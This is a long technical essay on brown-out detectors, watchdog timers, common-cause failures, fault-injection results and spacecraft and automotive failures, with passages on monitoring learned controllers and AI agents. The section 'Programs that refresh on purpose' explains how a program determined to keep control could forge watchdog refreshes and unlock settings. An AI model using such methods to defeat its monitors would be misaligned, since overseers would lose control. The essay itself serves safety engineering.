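Hysteresis is the difference between the voltage at which the detector trips and the higher voltage at which it releases the processor from reset. Suppose a weak battery delivers 2.9 volts with the motor on and 3.1 volts with it off, and the threshold is 3.0 volts with no hysteresis. The detector trips, and the reset turns the motor off. The voltage rises to 3.1, the program restarts and turns the motor on, and the voltage falls again. The motor would jerk on and off until the battery was flat. With 0.3 volts of hysteresis, the detector releases the processor only at 3.3 volts, which this battery can't reach, so the motor stays off. The Atmel note gives 0.2 to 0.3 volts as typical. The release voltage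 must also stay below what a healthy supply delivers, or the board would never start.

Response time is the delay between the voltage crossing the threshold and the reset taking effect. The reset has to take effect before the processor does any damage. Atmel's home-made detector draws only about half a microamp at 3 volts, but it is slow, so Atmel recommends it for batteries that run down gradually and not for supplies that change quickly. For the DS1232, the supply must take at least 300 microseconds to fall from 4.75 to 4.25 volts. (The Analog Devices note prints "300 ms", but its stated limit of 1.667 kilovolts per second fits only microseconds.) On the note's test board, the supply fell about 30 times more slowly than this limit. Very short supply disturbances can pass undetected.

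The supply voltage can also rise too slowly. The C8051F300 has a power-on circuit that holds the chip in reset while the supply rises, but if the rise takes longer than a millisecond, the chip may start before the voltage is high enough. Silicon Labs recommends an external detector for boards that cannot meet this limit.

### How a low supply can destroy the program

According to Atmel's note, the oscillator can keep running at close to one volt, so a processor may go on misreading instructions well below its minimum voltage. It might write a random value to a port register and turn the motor on. A reset repairs this damage by returning the registers to their starting values.

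A reset does not repair damage to the program, which is stored in flash memory that many of these chips can rewrite while running. To erase a 512-byte page of flash on a C8051F300, a program sets two enabling bits, writes the key codes A5H and F1H to a lock register, and then writes any value to any address in the page. A wrong key blocks further flash writes until the next reset, so random bytes are very unlikely to erase anything.

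But as with the Dallas chips' key, a jump into a routine that already contains the right steps bypasses the protection. Silicon Labs warns that this can happen when the voltage, clock frequency or temperature is outside its specified range, and that only reprogramming the chip will then repair the program. A watchdog can't fix this, because it can only restart the damaged program.

Silicon Labs lists many precautions for writing and erasing flash. The program should turn on the supply monitor in its very first instructions, and again inside each write or erase routine. It should contain only one routine of each kind, and both should check that the address is in the permitted range. If the chip runs from an external crystal, the program should switch to the internal oscillator during a write or erase, because electrical interference can disturb a crystal.

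The P89LPC9151 protects its flash more directly, with a separate detector that blocks all writing and erasing when the supply is below 2.4 volts. Software cannot disable this detector. The detector is off in the power-down modes, but the processor does not run instructions in those modes.

Even a correct reset can corrupt a byte in the EEPROM, a small memory for settings, by aborting a write in progress. A flash write that began at a safe voltage can fail in the same way if the voltage drops before the write finishes.

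### Warning or reset

A brown-out detector can send the processor an interrupt instead of resetting it. The program then has a moment to finish a flash write, save its data and turn off the motor, which may let the supply recover.

How long that moment lasts depends on the capacitor that powers the board as the supply fails. On the P89LPC9151, erasing and rewriting flash takes four milliseconds. The designer can set the warning at 3.2 volts, and flash writing stops working at 2.4, so the voltage can fall by at most 0.8 volts during the write. If the board draws 10 milliamps with the motor off, the capacitor must be at least 0.010 × 0.004 / 0.8 farads, or 50 microfarads. With the warning at 2.6 volts, it must be at least 200 microfarads. NXP also offers a warning at 2.4 volts, which would let the program turn off the motor but not save anything to flash.

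An interrupt works only if the program can still respond to it. On the P89LPC9151, three bits must all be 1 for the low-voltage warning to reach the processor, and a crashed program can clear any of them. The brown-out reset does not depend on those bits, and no software setting disables it while the processor is running. A designer should therefore rely on the reset for safety and treat the warning as a convenience. NXP says the reset voltage should be lower than the warning voltage, which gives the program a chance to respond before the reset.

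The brown-out reset can still be off when somebody needs it:

- The P89LPC9151 turns it off in total power-down mode, which a program enters by setting two bits. A watchdog on its own oscillator keeps running in that mode and can wake the chip with a reset, so here the separate clock also protects the supply monitor. The reset's threshold is 2.2, 2.4 or 3.0 volts, depending on two bits in UCFG1, and a program that can rewrite UCFG1 can lower it.
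- The C8051F300 starts with its supply monitor off after every power-up. Turning the monitor on causes an immediate reset, after which the chip starts again with the monitor running. The monitor's bit is in the same register as the missing-clock detector's, so a program that writes 04H to turn on the clock detector turns off the supply monitor. The correct value is 06H.
- On another 8051-family chip, the brown-out detector works only if someone has set a configuration fuse, according to Atmel's *AT89LP214 Datasheet*.

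The C8051F300's default is the hardest to defend. Its watchdog is on after every reset, but the supply-voltage monitor, which keeps the flash intact, stays off until the program it is supposed to protect enables it.

### Supervisors outside the chip

An external supervisor is a separate chip that does these jobs. The DS1232, for example, has eight pins and contains a supply monitor, a watchdog and a circuit for a reset button. The program refreshes the watchdog by sending pulses down a wire. The board's designer selects one of three timeouts by connecting a pin to ground, to the supply, or to nothing. No register controls any of this, so the program cannot turn the watchdog off.

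The DS1232 is less precise as a result. On the shortest setting, its watchdog may trip after 62.5 to 250 milliseconds. The program must therefore refresh it at least every 62.5 milliseconds, and the designer must assume that a hung program could run the motor for 250 milliseconds, which is far too long for the five-millisecond motor. Once the voltage recovers from a brown-out, the DS1232 also holds the processor in reset for another 250 milliseconds to one second. That gives memory chips and other parts time to become ready, but a machine that has to keep running may not be able to wait so long.

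A designer can also use an on-chip watchdog, with a short timeout for ordinary hangs and the DS1232 as a backup. Analog Devices describes a board that does this with an 8051-family processor. The board also has two supply monitors. The DS1232's trips at the higher voltage, so the processor's own monitor would act only if the DS1232 had failed. Analog Devices calls this redundant and jokes that anyone trying to test it "may be waiting a while". But a monitor that never acts in normal use could be broken for years before anyone found out. Someone should occasionally disconnect the DS1232 and lower the supply to check that the processor's monitor trips.

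A supervisor chip connected directly to the processor's reset pin may hold the pin at one voltage while the processor's own watchdog drives it toward the other to send out a reset pulse. In the Atmel note, a resistor of 1,000 to 5,000 ohms between the two chips lets either one drive the pin.

Safety assessors tend to prefer supply monitors and watchdogs on a separate chip. The main international standard for protective electronics, IEC 61508, does not require this. But Tom Meany, an Analog Devices engineer, writes in *Functional Safety for Integrated Circuits* (published by Hammerschmidt) that some assessors insist on it. Meany seems only partly convinced that a separate chip is needed. An on-chip monitor usually differs enough from the circuit it checks that the two are unlikely to fail in the same way at the same time. When they do, the cause is often interference, a supply problem or overheating,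 and Meany points out that these would probably affect a separate chip too.

Meany's point is right for hardware faults, since a DS1232 on the same board gets just as hot as the processor. But the DS1232's main advantage is against software faults, because a crashed program cannot change its settings. An on-chip watchdog can match that only if its settings are locked.

### Shared failures and the beta factor

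Engineers call each independent means of protection a channel. The beta factor is the share of a channel's failures that have a common cause, which makes the other channel fail too. Suppose a board has two watchdogs, one on the processor chip and one outside it, and each fails to trip once in every 1,000 hangs. If the failures are independent, both watchdogs fail in one hang out of a million.

Now suppose that 5% of each watchdog's failures have a shared cause. With p for the chance that one watchdog fails and β for the beta factor, the chance that both fail is

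βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term is 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 in a million. The second is 0.00095 squared, or 0.9 in a million. The total is about 51 in a million, so a 5% overlap makes joint failure about 51 times as likely as simple multiplication would predict.

| Beta factor | Both watchdogs fail, per million hangs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 5% | 51 |
| 10% | 101 |
| 25% | 251 |

The second watchdog is still well worth having. One watchdog alone would fail 1,000 times in a million, so even at 25% the pair fails only a quarter as often. A third identical watchdog would add very little, reducing the total from 51 to 50 in a million, because the shared failures would disable all three. A post from Analog Devices makes the same point about the standard's formula for two channels, in which the lowest failure rate the system can reach is beta multiplied by the rate of undetected dangerous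 failures. Zio (2025) says in a lecture on risk analysis that modern systems are highly redundant and still fail for this reason, and that analysts who leave out shared failures grossly underestimate the risk.

To reduce beta, a designer must find what the channels have in common. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, separates the root cause, which explains why one part failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why the others failed with it. In one of his examples, two pressure sensors connect to a pipe through the same small opening. Solids plug the opening, and neither sensor detects a dangerous rise in pressure. The plug is the root cause and the shared opening is the coupling factor. Technicians could also miscalibrate both sensors, which separate openings would not prevent. His coupling factors include the same hardware, software, location, procedures and maintenance staff.

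A shared crystal is an obvious coupling factor between the two watchdogs, and a separate oscillator removes it. The watchdogs could still fail together because they share a supply, or because the same engineer chose both timeouts, perhaps from the same wrong figure in a data sheet.

When a monitor shares a camera with a learned controller, the camera is the coupling factor. Giving the monitor a second camera of the same model would remove some of the shared failures, but not those caused by fog or low sun. Giving it a radar instead would probably remove more.

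Reliable values for beta are hard to get. IEC 61508 has a checklist of about 40 yes-or-no questions about factors such as physical separation, design differences and staff training. Rausand reports that the answers lead to a beta between 0.5% and 5% for the electronics that make the decision, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for final elements, such as valves. The standard has a different method for two channels on one chip, which accepts a beta of up to 25%. Meany calls this high compared with the other figures, and notes that the standard gives no guidance on the independence of a circuit from its own on-chip monitor, as with a processor and its built-in watchdog.

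*Common cause failures in safety-instrumented systems*, a study of the Norwegian oil and gas industry, reports few systematic attempts outside nuclear power to check these numbers against experience. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, estimated beta factors for the same industry from operational experience, and their values were higher than those in many earlier sources. These values are for valves and gas detectors, not watchdogs, but they are a reason to distrust a low beta factor based only on a checklist.

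The beta-factor model assumes that every shared failure disables all the channels, so with three watchdogs it cannot represent an event that disables only two. Rausand also criticises how engineers usually account for removing a shared cause. They lower beta but leave the total failure rate unchanged, which counts the removed failures as independent ones when they should no longer be counted at all. If separate oscillators eliminate the clock failures that two watchdogs used to share, both beta and p may need to change.

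## What a refresh signal proves

A separate clock and power supply keep a watchdog counting when the processor fails, but they don't help if the failed program keeps sending refreshes. The refresh is all the watchdog receives from the program, so it should be a signal that a crashed program can't easily produce. Which failures a refresh rules out depends on the kind of watchdog.

### The plain timeout

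A refresh to a plain watchdog shows that the processor reached the refresh instruction at some point during the timeout. This rules out a stopped processor and a program stuck in a loop that contains no refresh, but not a program stuck in a loop that contains one. Analog Devices' *Why would a customer require a windowed watchdog part* gives the example of a stuck processor that sends refresh pulses continuously, which never trips a plain watchdog.

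A shorter timeout makes the refresh better evidence, because it shows that the program was running more recently. Pont and Ong (2002), in *Using watchdog timers to improve the reliability of TTCS embedded systems*, give rules for choosing the timeout on 8051-family chips. In their time-triggered programs, a timer ticks at a fixed interval, such as every millisecond, and a scheduler then runs whatever tasks are due. If a late task would be dangerous, they suggest a timeout only slightly longer than the tick interval, such as 1.1 milliseconds for a 1-millisecond tick. This usually requires a crystal, because cheaper oscillators are not accurate enough. For the many systems that can tolerate an occasional late task, they suggest refreshing every millisecond with a timeout of about 100 milliseconds, so that only a serious blockage causes a reset.

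A timeout that is too long can make the watchdog useless. Pont and Ong describe a car whose braking system has a 500-millisecond watchdog. At 70 miles per hour, the car travels about 15 metres before the system begins to switch to its backup.

A program that finds an error can also force a reset by deliberately not refreshing the watchdog. Pont and Ong use this against random jumps. They fill the unused part of the program memory with instructions that do nothing and put an endless loop at the end. A program that jumps there runs through these instructions into the loop and stops refreshing the watchdog, which then resets the chip.

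How well this works depends on the size of the memory. The 8051's program counter, the register that holds the address of the next instruction, can hold any address in a 64-kilobyte range. If a fault sets it to a random value, the chance of landing in the trap is 97% for a two-kilobyte program in a 64-kilobyte memory. In a four-kilobyte memory the chance is 50%, because the chip ignores the upper address bits and the program effectively appears 16 times in the address range. The other jumps land in the program, where they may reach the refresh.

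### Refreshes that come too early

A window watchdog trips if the refresh comes too early or too late, so it catches a stuck loop that refreshes continuously. Analog Devices' *Comparison of Internal and External Watchdog Timers* points out that a window watchdog can also catch a crystal that starts to run at a harmonic, a multiple of its normal frequency. The program then runs too fast and its refreshes arrive early. The watchdog can detect this fault only if it has its own clock.

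One mode of Freescale's Coldfire+ chips accepts a refresh only in the last quarter of the timeout. A crashed program can still meet this requirement repeatedly. Crashed programs often run in loops, and a loop takes about the same time on every pass, so if its first refresh falls inside the window, the rest probably will too. Ganssle considers the odds of a crashed program refreshing at the right time tiny. They would be if each refresh came at a random moment, because the chance of hitting the last quarter ten times in a row would then be about one in a million.

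In a 2007 experiment, researchers injected faults into a processor while it copied an image from memory to a display. Some of the faulty runs refreshed the watchdog too fast, which a plain watchdog cannot detect. Others refreshed it inside the window, so neither a plain nor a windowed watchdog could detect them.

A window requires the programmer to know the program's shortest running time as well as its longest. The allowed range can be narrow, as it is with the MAX42500, a supervisor chip for industrial equipment. According to Analog Devices' *MAX42500 Four- to Seven-Input Industrial Power System Monitor Family* (2025), each cycle has a closed part, in which a refresh causes a fault, followed by an open part. The designer sets both in steps of at least 1.6 milliseconds. The motor from the opening example needs a command every five milliseconds. Setting 1.6 milliseconds closed and 3.2 open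 would be too long, because the chip's oscillator may run 10% slow and stretch the total from 4.8 milliseconds to 5.3. The designer therefore has to choose 1.6 and 1.6. To allow for oscillator error in both directions, the program must refresh between 1.8 and 2.9 milliseconds after the previous refresh.

The first cycle after a reset has no closed part and can be up to 15 times longer, to give the processor time to start. With these settings it could last 48 milliseconds, so the board has to keep the motor off until the first refresh.

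### Checking the order of the steps

A program can skip half its work and still refresh on time. To prevent this, Ganssle makes the refresh depend on a variable called "state", which the program changes as it goes through the main loop:

1. At the start of the loop, the program sets the variable to 5555H.
2. A first check routine confirms that it is 5555H and adds 1111H, which makes 6666H.
3. At the end of the loop, the program adds 2222H, which makes 8888H.
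4. A second check routine confirms that it is 8888H, refreshes the watchdog and sets the variable to zero.

If either check fails, the program halts and the watchdog resets the chip. A crashed program that repeatedly calls the second routine can't prevent the reset, because the variable is zero after the first call.

A reader, Steve Ciricillo, found a flaw in this scheme. A crashed program can jump past the check in the second routine and land directly on the refresh. In *Embedded Muse 89*, Ganssle (2003) therefore repeated the check immediately after the refresh. The stray jump still produces one refresh, but the program then halts, so the watchdog trips one timeout later than it should.

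The scheme also checks only the steps the programmer has marked. Suppose the motor program reads its sensors and sets the motor between steps 2 and 3. A fault that jumps from the end of step 2 to the start of step 3 would skip both actions, and the sum would still be 8888H. Analog Devices' *Improving Industrial Functional Safety Compliance with High Performance Supervisory Circuits* describes a finer-grained version, in which every routine writes its own code word into a list and the program refreshes the watchdog only if the whole list is correct.

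Programs with several tasks need a different check, because one task can die while the others carry on. Ganssle has each task increase a counter whenever it runs. Once a second, say, a separate task compares the counters with a minimum and a maximum, and refreshes the watchdog only if all of them are in range. A task that runs every 50 milliseconds should have a count of about 20. (A refresh from an interrupt would defeat the purpose, since interrupts can continue after a task has died, as in the Toyota case.)

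Some faults are too small for any of these checks to detect. Pont and Ong give an example using 8051 instructions, which are one to three bytes long. A program is about to execute the three-byte instruction at address 0100H when a single flipped bit changes the program counter to 0101H. The processor takes the second byte of that instruction for the start of a new one. It performs an unintended subtraction, may or may not take a jump, and overwrites a byte of memory. If it doesn't take the jump, it is back in step with the program after three wrong instructions, but the program has lost two of its settings and has a wrong value in memory. The wrong instructions take five machine cycles instead of four, so the next refresh comes one microsecond late at 12 MHz. No practical window is narrow enough to detect that delay, and every later marker is in its proper place.

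### Questions and answers

A question-and-answer watchdog sends a changing value and trips unless the processor returns the correct computed reply in time. In this mode, the processor reads an eight-bit key from the MAX42500. It computes a new bit, which is 1 if an odd number of the key's fourth, fifth, sixth and eighth bits from the right are 1, and 0 otherwise. The processor then shifts the key one place to the left, dropping the leftmost bit, puts the new bit on the right and writes the result back while the window is open.

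For example, if the key is 00100011, the four bits are 0, 1, 0 and 0. One of them is 1, so the new bit is 1 and the reply is 01000111. The reply to 01000111 is 10001110, and the reply to that is 00011100. The sequence goes through all 255 nonzero values before it repeats.

A program that writes random bytes has about a 1 in 256 chance of giving the right reply, and a single wrong reply can trip the watchdog, though the designer can set the chip to wait for two faults in a row. Texas Instruments' *TPS389C03-Q1* (2022) describes a stricter version with a counter that starts at 3, goes down by one for each correct answer, and returns to 3 after a wrong one.

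Analog Devices argues that this kind of watchdog can detect more faults than a sequence check can, because a correct reply shows that the processor can still calculate. But the reply tests only the operations used to compute it. The sample code for the MAX42500 uses shifts and a few logical operations but no multiplication, which is the operation a neural network performs most. A processor with a faulty multiplier would therefore give correct replies indefinitely.

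### What the safety standard allows

IEC 61508 rates such mechanisms by their diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous hardware failures they detect. Low coverage means at least 60%, medium at least 90% and high at least 99%. Table A.10 in part 2 of the standard sets the highest of these classes a designer may claim for each way of monitoring the program sequence.

| Type of check, with a separate clock | What a refresh shows | What can still go wrong unnoticed | Highest coverage a designer may claim |
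|---|---|---|---|
| Plain timeout | The program reached the refresh recently | A stuck loop that contains the refresh | Low |
| Window | The refresh came neither too early nor too late | Skipped steps, if the timing is about right | Medium |
| Window and sequence check | The marked steps also ran in order | Wrong data, and faults between the markers | High |
| Question and answer, with a window | The processor also calculated the reply | Wrong data, and faults in operations the reply does not use | No entry of its own |

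These classes are upper limits rather than measured rates, so a window watchdog with a badly chosen window may detect far less than 90% of failures. Analog Devices notes that for designs outside the standard's list, only tests that deliberately introduce faults can validate a claim. The classes also cover only hardware failures, so a design with high coverage may still contain a programming mistake that sends the motor the wrong command on every pass.

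### What fault-injection experiments found

In a fault-injection experiment, engineers deliberately corrupt a running system, usually by flipping a single bit, and record what happens. Hannius and Karlsson did this to a prototype controller for a Volvo Aero engine in *Impact of Soft Errors in a Jet Engine Controller* (2012). One computer board ran the control program and another simulated the engine during an acceleration. The boards ran about 1,000 times slower than a real controller, so the watchdog's ten-second timeout corresponds to about ten milliseconds on a real one.

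In one series of 991 runs, one randomly selected register bit was flipped per run. The flip had no effect in 715 runs. The table shows what detected the errors in the other 276.

| Detected by | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware exceptions | 200 | 72.5% |
| Watchdog | 32 | 11.6% |
| Range checks in the software | 13 | 4.7% |
| Other software checks | 12 | 4.3% |
| Nothing, with a negligible effect on the engine | 15 | 5.4% |
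| Nothing, with an output more than 5% wrong | 4 | 1.4% |

A hardware exception occurs when the processor cannot carry out an operation, such as executing an invalid instruction or accessing a forbidden address. Exceptions normally occur long before a watchdog's countdown ends, so the 32 errors the watchdog caught are probably ones that nothing else would have caught. Without the watchdog, undetected errors would have risen from 19 to 51. The original 8051 has no exceptions of this kind, so on that chip the watchdog would also have had to catch many of the other 200 errors.

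The watchdog did better against faults that disrupt the order of execution. When Hannius and Karlsson flipped bits in the program counter, it caught 17 of 57 errors (30%), compared with 97 of 1,119 (9%) in the code that meters the fuel.

*Trikarenos* (2024) reports very different proportions for a chip with three processor cores that run the same program and outvote a faulty one. In 100,000 simulated bit-flips, the chip failed 904 times. In 822 of those failures (91%) it hung, which a watchdog would catch. It raised an exception in 42 and gave a wrong result in 40. The voting corrected every fault inside the cores, including those that would have produced wrong results. Most of the remaining failures came from the unprotected connections between the chip's parts, and nearly all of those failures were hangs.

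So a watchdog's share of the detected errors depends heavily on what else protects the chip. The 12% and 91% figures cannot be compared directly with the standard's classes, because those classes concern failures of the program sequence, not every flipped bit.

Designers should worry most about failures that leave the timing intact. *ITHICA* (2026) uses the term silent data corruption for a wrong result with no sign of an error. *Impact of Soft Errors in a Brake-by-Wire System* (2007) reports that 769 of 3,149 bit-flips in the registers of a brake controller caused undetected wrong outputs, and 188 of those were dangerous. *CHAOS* (2026), which describes a fault-injection tool for simulated processors, found that hangs were less common than crashes and silent corruption. Hangs became rarer still at high fault rates, because the programs crashed before they could hang.

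### Programs that refresh on purpose

All these watchdogs are designed to catch accidental faults. A program written to keep control of the processor could wait for the window, set Ganssle's variable to 8888H and calculate the right reply using the MAX42500's published sample code. The designer can lock the MAX42500's watchdog settings, but the lock bit stays writable, so such a program could probably unlock them.

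Stajano and Anderson (2000), in *The Grenade Timer*, solved this problem by doing without the refresh. Their design was for cheap microcontrollers that run programs from outside, such as an electricity meter that also runs a bank's payment program. If the bank's program never gave the processor back, the meter could not cut off the power when the customer's credit ran out. Larger processors have a protected mode, which lets the operating system take back control from any program, but most cheap microcontrollers at the time did not.

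In their design, the operating system loads a count into the timer, for example 20 million clock cycles, starts the countdown and hands the processor to the guest program. After that, nothing can reload or stop the timer, not even the operating system. When the count reaches zero, the timer resets the processor and the operating system takes over again. A guest that finishes early can trigger the reset immediately, but it cannot delay it.

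The time limit would be worthless if the guest could overwrite the operating system, which runs first after the reset. In Stajano and Anderson's design, the timer therefore fixes the top bits of every memory address during the countdown, so the guest can reach only its own part of memory and the devices assigned to it.

They compare the difference between the two timers to the difference between a checksum and a cryptographic hash. Both are short values calculated from a message and used to detect changes to it. The MAX42500 can protect its messages with a checksum, which catches a bit flipped by electrical noise. An attacker who changes the message can calculate a new checksum to match, whereas a good hash makes it practically impossible to find another message with the same value.

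The grenade timer limits how long a program runs but not what it does in that time. At 12 MHz, 20 million cycles last 1.7 seconds, which is a long time for a hostile program with access to the motor. The timer also interrupts well-behaved programs, so a long job has to save its progress and continue after the reset. Stajano and Anderson admit that their way of passing control back and forth is not very elegant. Even so, for code that nobody trusts, a fixed time budget is much stronger protection than a refresh, because there is no refresh signal for the program to forge. An AI agent could get a budget of computing time on the same principle.

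### Wrong answers on time

A watchdog can show that a program is running, and a window watchdog can show that it is running at about the right speed. Neither detects that a program is using corrupt data, unless the data is bad enough to disrupt how the program runs. Ganssle describes a kitchen fan whose program went wrong without stopping. The fan still responded to its buttons, but all three speed buttons gave high speed, and the owner had to restart it at the breaker panel. Ganssle doesn't know whether the fan had a watchdog, but doubts that a conventional one would have helped.

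A learned controller can fail like this without any corrupt data. Many such controllers are feed-forward networks, which pass numbers through their layers once, from the inputs to the output. A small one for the motor might have four sensor readings as inputs, 16 units in the middle and one output, the motor's power. Each pass takes 4 × 16 + 16 = 80 multiplications. On an 8051 at 12 MHz, the multiplications alone take 320 microseconds, whatever the sensor readings are.

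Suppose the network was never trained on an overheated motor and responds to one with full power. The program still does its 80 multiplications, reaches every marker in the right order, refreshes the watchdog inside the window, and calculates the correct reply to its question. The running time may vary slightly, for instance because the code skips some work for units with negative values, but this variation doesn't depend on whether the network's output is sensible.

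The detection rates from fault injection don't apply to this kind of error. In the jet-engine tests, every wrong output began with a flipped bit, and most flipped bits that had an effect also caused an exception or a hang. A badly trained network gives wrong answers on working hardware. Diagnostic coverage excludes such errors by definition, so a designer could truthfully claim 99% coverage for a controller that runs an overheated motor at full power.

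The watchdog is still worth having, because the computer that runs the network can hang like any other. It is slightly more useful with language models, since the length of their answers varies and a time limit can stop one that never finishes. But the time limit can't detect a wrong answer that finishes on time.

An engineer could extend the question-and-answer idea to the network itself. The program would feed the network a stored input between two motor commands and compare the output with the stored correct one. This would catch a broken multiplier and many kinds of damage to the parameters, and the multiplication would take roughly another 320 microseconds for the small motor network. But the check only shows that the network is still the one the engineer installed, so a network that was wrong about overheated motors from the start would still pass.

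To catch that, something has to check the output or its effect on the machine. The program could withhold the refresh whenever the network's command was outside a permitted range, and the watchdog would then stop the motor. The jet-engine controller had range checks on physical quantities such as shaft speed. In the fuel-metering code, they caught 103 of the 1,119 errors, slightly more than the watchdog did. Another 151 errors got past every check, and 65 of those changed the outputs by more than 5%.

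## How watchdogs and interlocks have failed in the field

Fault-injection tests measure what a watchdog catches when engineers have switched it on and connected it properly. In several well-known accidents, the watchdog was off or missing, or it was refreshed by code that could keep running after the important part of the program had stopped working. Some of the cases involve a simpler device, the interlock, which is a switch, fuse or circuit that blocks a dangerous action unless some condition holds. For example, an interlock prevents a microwave oven from starting with its door open.

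### Clementine's unused watchdog

The lunar probe Clementine lost its fuel in May 1994 with its hardware watchdog unused. A software timeout should have limited each thruster firing to 100 milliseconds, but according to *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (Hoffman, Ebert and colleagues, 1999), the thrusters stayed open for 11 minutes, 6,600 times that limit.

The controllers on Earth had plenty of warning. Ganssle reports that they had already used a hardware reset about 16 times to revive the probe's software, roughly once every six days since launch. The processor had also survived some 3,000 floating-point exceptions, arithmetic errors such as dividing by zero. After another exception on 7 May, the data from the probe turned to nonsense and then froze. The controllers sent software resets for 20 minutes, but these had no effect because a program must be running to carry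 them out. A hardware reset finally worked, but by then the probe was spinning at 80 revolutions per minute and had almost no fuel. It had finished mapping the Moon but could not make its planned flight past an asteroid.

A watchdog with a one-second timeout would have cut the firing from 660 seconds to about one if the hang also stopped the program from refreshing it. Accounts of the failure differ, so it is uncertain whether the refreshes would have stopped. NASA's *Redundant Verification of Critical Command Timing* (1997) describes a spacecraft, probably Clementine, whose engineers wrote a patch for a defective countdown timer but left it out of a software upload. The thrusters kept firing after they should have stopped. The project had also planned an independent watchdog but never built it, for lack of resources. If the program was still running with a broken timer, it might have kept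 refreshing a watchdog. A hardware limit on each firing would have closed the valves whether or not the program had hung.

The National Academies' *Mission Implementation* reports that the team built Clementine in 22 months and launched it before they had written and tested all the software. The budget was so rigid that funds ran short just before launch. The reviewers thought another six to eight months would have been much more realistic. Ganssle blames the loss on "a few lines of watchdog code". Those lines would have been quick to type, but someone also had to decide where the refreshes belonged and test them.

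### A satellite that waited for a cosmic ray

LightSail 1, a small satellite that the Planetary Society launched in May 2015 to test a solar sail, had no working automatic reset when it needed one. Two days into the flight, a data file grew past 32 megabytes and crashed the software. The maker of the satellite's computer board had fixed this fault in a later version, which LightSail did not have. Reboot commands from the ground had no effect.

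The team's remaining hope was that a charged particle would hit the electronics and force a restart, which happens to small satellites fairly often. After eight days of silence, the satellite restarted and later unfolded its sail. Radiation is normally one of the reasons for fitting a watchdog, but here it seems to have caused the restart that a watchdog should have triggered about eight days earlier.

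### NEAR's hardware limit

Clementine's loss led the engineers of another asteroid probe, NEAR, to put their thruster limit in hardware. Each software command opened a thruster valve for only 20 or 40 milliseconds before a circuit closed it, so a hung computer could not hold it open. NEAR still lost 29 kilograms of fuel on 20 December 1998, which used up all its reserves.

The NEAR probe's trouble began with a safety check in its software, which was supposed to shut down the main engine if the probe accelerated sideways by more than 0.10 metres per second squared. The normal jolt of the engine starting probably exceeded 0.15, so the software aborted the burn within a fraction of a second. It then ran a script for aborted burns that was missing a command to hand control of the probe's orientation from the thrusters to its reaction wheels, heavy spinning wheels that turn a spacecraft without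 using fuel.

Over the next eight hours or so, the software made 15 attempts to slow the probe's rotation and fired the thrusters thousands of times. The hardware limit did not prevent this because every firing was a new command from a running program. A separate software rule interrupted long bursts by switching to a backup computer, but it allowed only five switches, and NEAR probably burned most of the fuel after the fifth. Hoffman and colleagues ran 128 simulations but could not explain the whole sequence.

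The limit was still worth having. In one simulation on a ground copy of the electronics, an old firing command remained active after a computer switchover, and the simulated thruster stayed fully on for more than 30 seconds. On the real probe, the thruster circuits switch off when no working computer is in control.

NEAR's review board was certain that no processor had reset during the event and found no evidence of a hardware failure. The Aerospace Corporation, which investigates failures of US military space missions, gave a simpler account in 2007, however. It wrote that NEAR's computer had crashed much as Clementine's had, and that a hard-wired watchdog saved the probe by instantly cutting off each firing. NEAR is better evidence for limiting the total fuel used as well as the length of each firing. The limit on length protects against a stuck command, but only a limit on total fuel would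 have protected against a program that kept commanding more firings. A monitor for a learned controller needs both limits, since a network can easily repeat a bad command that is harmless once.

### Mars Pathfinder's resets

The Mars Pathfinder lander, which began to reset itself after landing in July 1997, is the usual example of a watchdog that worked. *What really happened on Mars?* (Reeves, 1997) is a first-hand account by the leader of its software team.

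Pathfinder's program consisted of many tasks, and a higher-priority task could interrupt a lower-priority one. Instrument data arrived in 125-millisecond cycles. In each cycle, a distribution task passed the new data on, and then a scheduling task prepared the next cycle. The scheduling task first checked that the distribution task had finished. If it hadn't, the computer reset.

The weather instrument had a task of its own with a low priority. It shared a list with the distribution task, and a lock prevented both from using the list at once. The resets came about like this:

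1. The weather task took the lock.
2. Before it could release the lock, several tasks of medium priority interrupted it.
3. The distribution task needed the list and had to wait for the lock.
4. The medium-priority tasks kept running, so the weather task could not finish and release it.
5. The scheduling task started, found the distribution task unfinished and declared the error that triggered the reset.

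Engineers call this priority inversion, because an important task ends up waiting for unimportant ones. Each reset cancelled the rest of the lander's planned activities for that day, but data already collected stayed in memory as long as the power was on.

The team repeated the same activities on a laboratory copy of the system, using a tool that logged what every task was doing, and reproduced the fault in less than 18 hours. The remedy was priority inheritance, in which a task holding a lock temporarily gets the priority of the highest-priority task waiting for that lock. The weather task would then run ahead of the medium-priority tasks and release the lock. The operating system already had this option, but its maker had left it off to save time.

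The setting applied to every lock of the same type, and nobody knew at first what else turning it on would change. The team and the operating system's maker analysed the effects and tested the new version. They then sent only the differences between the old and new programs to Mars, where a special routine on the lander applied them, and the resets stopped.

By Reeves's account, the check that saved Pathfinder was a deadline check in software. He mentions no hardware timer, although Ganssle credits "a reliable watchdog" with saving the mission. The check therefore ran on the processor it was guarding, much like the timeout that failed on Clementine. It worked because only one task was stuck and the scheduling task, which had almost the highest priority in the system, could still run. It would have failed if the whole processor had hung.

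The team had seen this reset before the landing but could not get it to repeat. In a later article, *Priority Inversion*, Reeves explains that they could treat such faults as less urgent because they knew the lander would recover. They had even tested it through several resets in a row during the descent. "We had our priorities right," he writes. The decision seems reasonable for a lander that would lose at most a day's work on the surface, though it depended on having tested the recovery beforehand.

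### The Toyota throttle litigation

According to Koopman (2010), the worst mistake with watchdogs is not using one, and the second worst is refreshing the watchdog from a timer interrupt, which can keep running after the main program has hung. Koopman considers the second mistake in some ways worse than having the watchdog off, because people believe they are protected.

The best-known alleged case involves Toyota cars with electronic throttles, in which software reads the accelerator pedal and moves the throttle. Toyota recalled millions of cars in 2009 and 2010 after reports of sudden acceleration. In October 2013, an Oklahoma jury held the company liable for the crash of a 2005 Camry that killed one woman and injured another.

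Michael Barr, a software engineer who had examined Toyota's source code for the plaintiffs, testified that a timer interrupt refreshed the Camry's watchdog whether or not the main tasks were running. A single flipped bit in the operating system's memory could stop a task for good. One task, which he called Task X because its real name was confidential, calculated the throttle angle and ran several of the safety checks. If Task X stopped, he said, the throttle could stay open and the watchdog would not trip. A second chip could still cut the engine's power, but in his account it reacted to a change at the brake pedal, so a driver who was already braking when the task stopped might have had to release the brake first. Koopman also testified for the plaintiffs, so he is not a neutral observer of the case.

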